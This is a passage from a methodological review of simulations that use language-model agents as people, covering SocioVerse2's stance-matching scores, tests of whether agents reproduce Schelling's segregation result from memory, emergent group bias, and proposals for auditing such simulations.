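The results in SocioVerse2 suggest the same problem. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulation of 1,000 real Twitter users during the MeToo, abortion-rights and Black Lives Matter movements, in which language models played the 300 most influential users. These agents took the same stance as the real users between 90 and 97 per cent of the time. But their F1 score, which is low when a method misses the less common answers, was only 0.34 to 0.37. If the score gives each of the three stances equal weight, as is usual, an agent that always gave the most common stance would score about 0.32 or 0.33. The agents therefore reproduced the majority well but the dissenters poorly, and dissenters often start or stop a chain of reactions.

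The simulations did follow changes in opinion over time better than rules alone. For MeToo, the correlation with the real course of opinion was 0.483 in the best rule-only simulation and 0.724 in the best simulation that combined language-model users with 700 rule-based ones. For abortion rights, it rose from 0.733 to 0.758. A model may capture the general direction of a crowd's opinion without capturing how much opinions vary within the crowd.

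### Aggregation or recall?

Language models may also reproduce Schelling's result because it was in their training data. The result appears in textbooks, lecture notes and playable essays, and a model has probably been trained on many of them. A prompt about two groups, eight neighbouring places and a decision to move looks a lot like those texts. The agents might then separate because the texts describe that outcome, and not because their choices add up in an unexpected way. Cheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues report no test for this, and neither does the SocioVerse2 team for Chicago.

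Cheng and colleagues collected the ratings in advance and then ran an ordinary checkerboard simulation, so no model was shown the board or could steer it towards the famous segregated pattern. The segregation therefore came from aggregating the ratings. Only the ratings themselves could reflect the model's training data or the sentence in the prompt that specified its preferences.

Other researchers could use the same idea as a check by asking the model what it would do with each number of like neighbours from zero to eight, turning the answers into a fixed rule, and running the simulation with that rule instead of the model. If the board segregates as much as it did with the model deciding live, the usual mechanism is enough to explain the result. If the live agents segregate much more, something besides their stated preferences is contributing to the segregation.

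An even sharper test for recall is to give language-model agents a preference that should mathematically lead to a different outcome. On Pancs and Vriend's grid, agents stay mostly mixed if they like an even mix best and dislike being in the majority as much as being in the minority. Language-model agents with that preference should stay mixed too, and if they separate anyway, they are probably repeating Schelling's familiar result. Disguising the problem also helps test for recall. Blando and colleagues' neighbours, who praise the sky or the fire, look much less like Schelling's example than white and black households do, but the rest of their simulation was too close to the original to test recall.

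Liu and colleagues come closest to such a test. In their simulated neighbourhood, white and black households decide over 20 periods whether to leave, and the researchers measure the difference between the two groups' departure rates. They tested four rules they expected to widen the gap and four they expected to narrow it. A dislike of being in the minority widened it most consistently, and a preference for integration narrowed it most clearly. So the agents responded to the rules rather than producing the same outcome every time. The first result also fits the theory, in which dislike of being outnumbered drives the separation.

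Timing also helps identify an aggregation effect, because agents need time to react to one another. In a game where cooperation was supposed to spread from person to person, Liu and colleagues found that some rules changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did. Anyone who looked only at the final total would have attributed this change to contagion, which could not have caused it.

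The clearest evidence for aggregation comes from comparing agents alone with the same agents in a group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in 2025 that populations of language-model agents can settle on shared conventions, and that the group can develop a bias towards one option even when the agents show no bias individually. Such a bias must arise while the agents interact, since it is absent from their separate answers. This resembles Schelling's result, and it implies that testing a single model for bias, as developers usually do, can miss a bias that appears when many copies interact.

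### How the researchers who use the method reply

One objection to the audits is that every method is sensitive to something. Rule-based models depend on their starting conditions, and survey results depend on how questions are worded. Ye and colleagues agree, but argue that other fields routinely check for their own weaknesses, while simulations with language models mostly lack such checks. They propose a taxonomy of things to vary, from the format of a persona to the size of the population. They also propose a report card on which researchers state their claim, choose the variations in advance and record whether the claim still held.

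According to the card, some kinds of sensitivity are informative. If an echo chamber forms only when the starting network is already clustered, the researcher has learned a condition the claim depends on. If it forms only when the personas are written as bullet points, the claim describes the software rather than people.

Others argue that language models aren't people, so simulations built on them should only be used to suggest hypotheses. Ye and colleagues partly accept this. They would require few checks for a study that only explores an idea, more for one that claims to explain why something happens, and the most for one that recommends a policy. They give the same answer to the complaint that full audits cost too much, since exploratory studies wouldn't need one.

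Liu and colleagues defend the method by showing that some of its conclusions become stable as more combinations of model and wording are tested. They ran the common-fund game with 268 combinations across four language models, and the same rule was the most powerful in every random sample of eight or more. Conclusions about which of the weaker rules had any effect were less stable, and samples of 40 matched the full set only 80 per cent of the time. Across their four simulated settings, 12 of the 23 rules had a clear effect in the direction the researchers had predicted. They recommend using the method to choose which explanations to test on people, but say it can't replace those tests.

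Li and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that the language models can be the subject of the study rather than stand-ins for humans. If companies let such agents trade, negotiate or book homes for their customers, what the agents do to one another will matter whether or not people would have done the same. The results still depend on the model, though, since the same message board that raised o1-mini's city from 0.856 to 0.934 barely changed o3-mini's.
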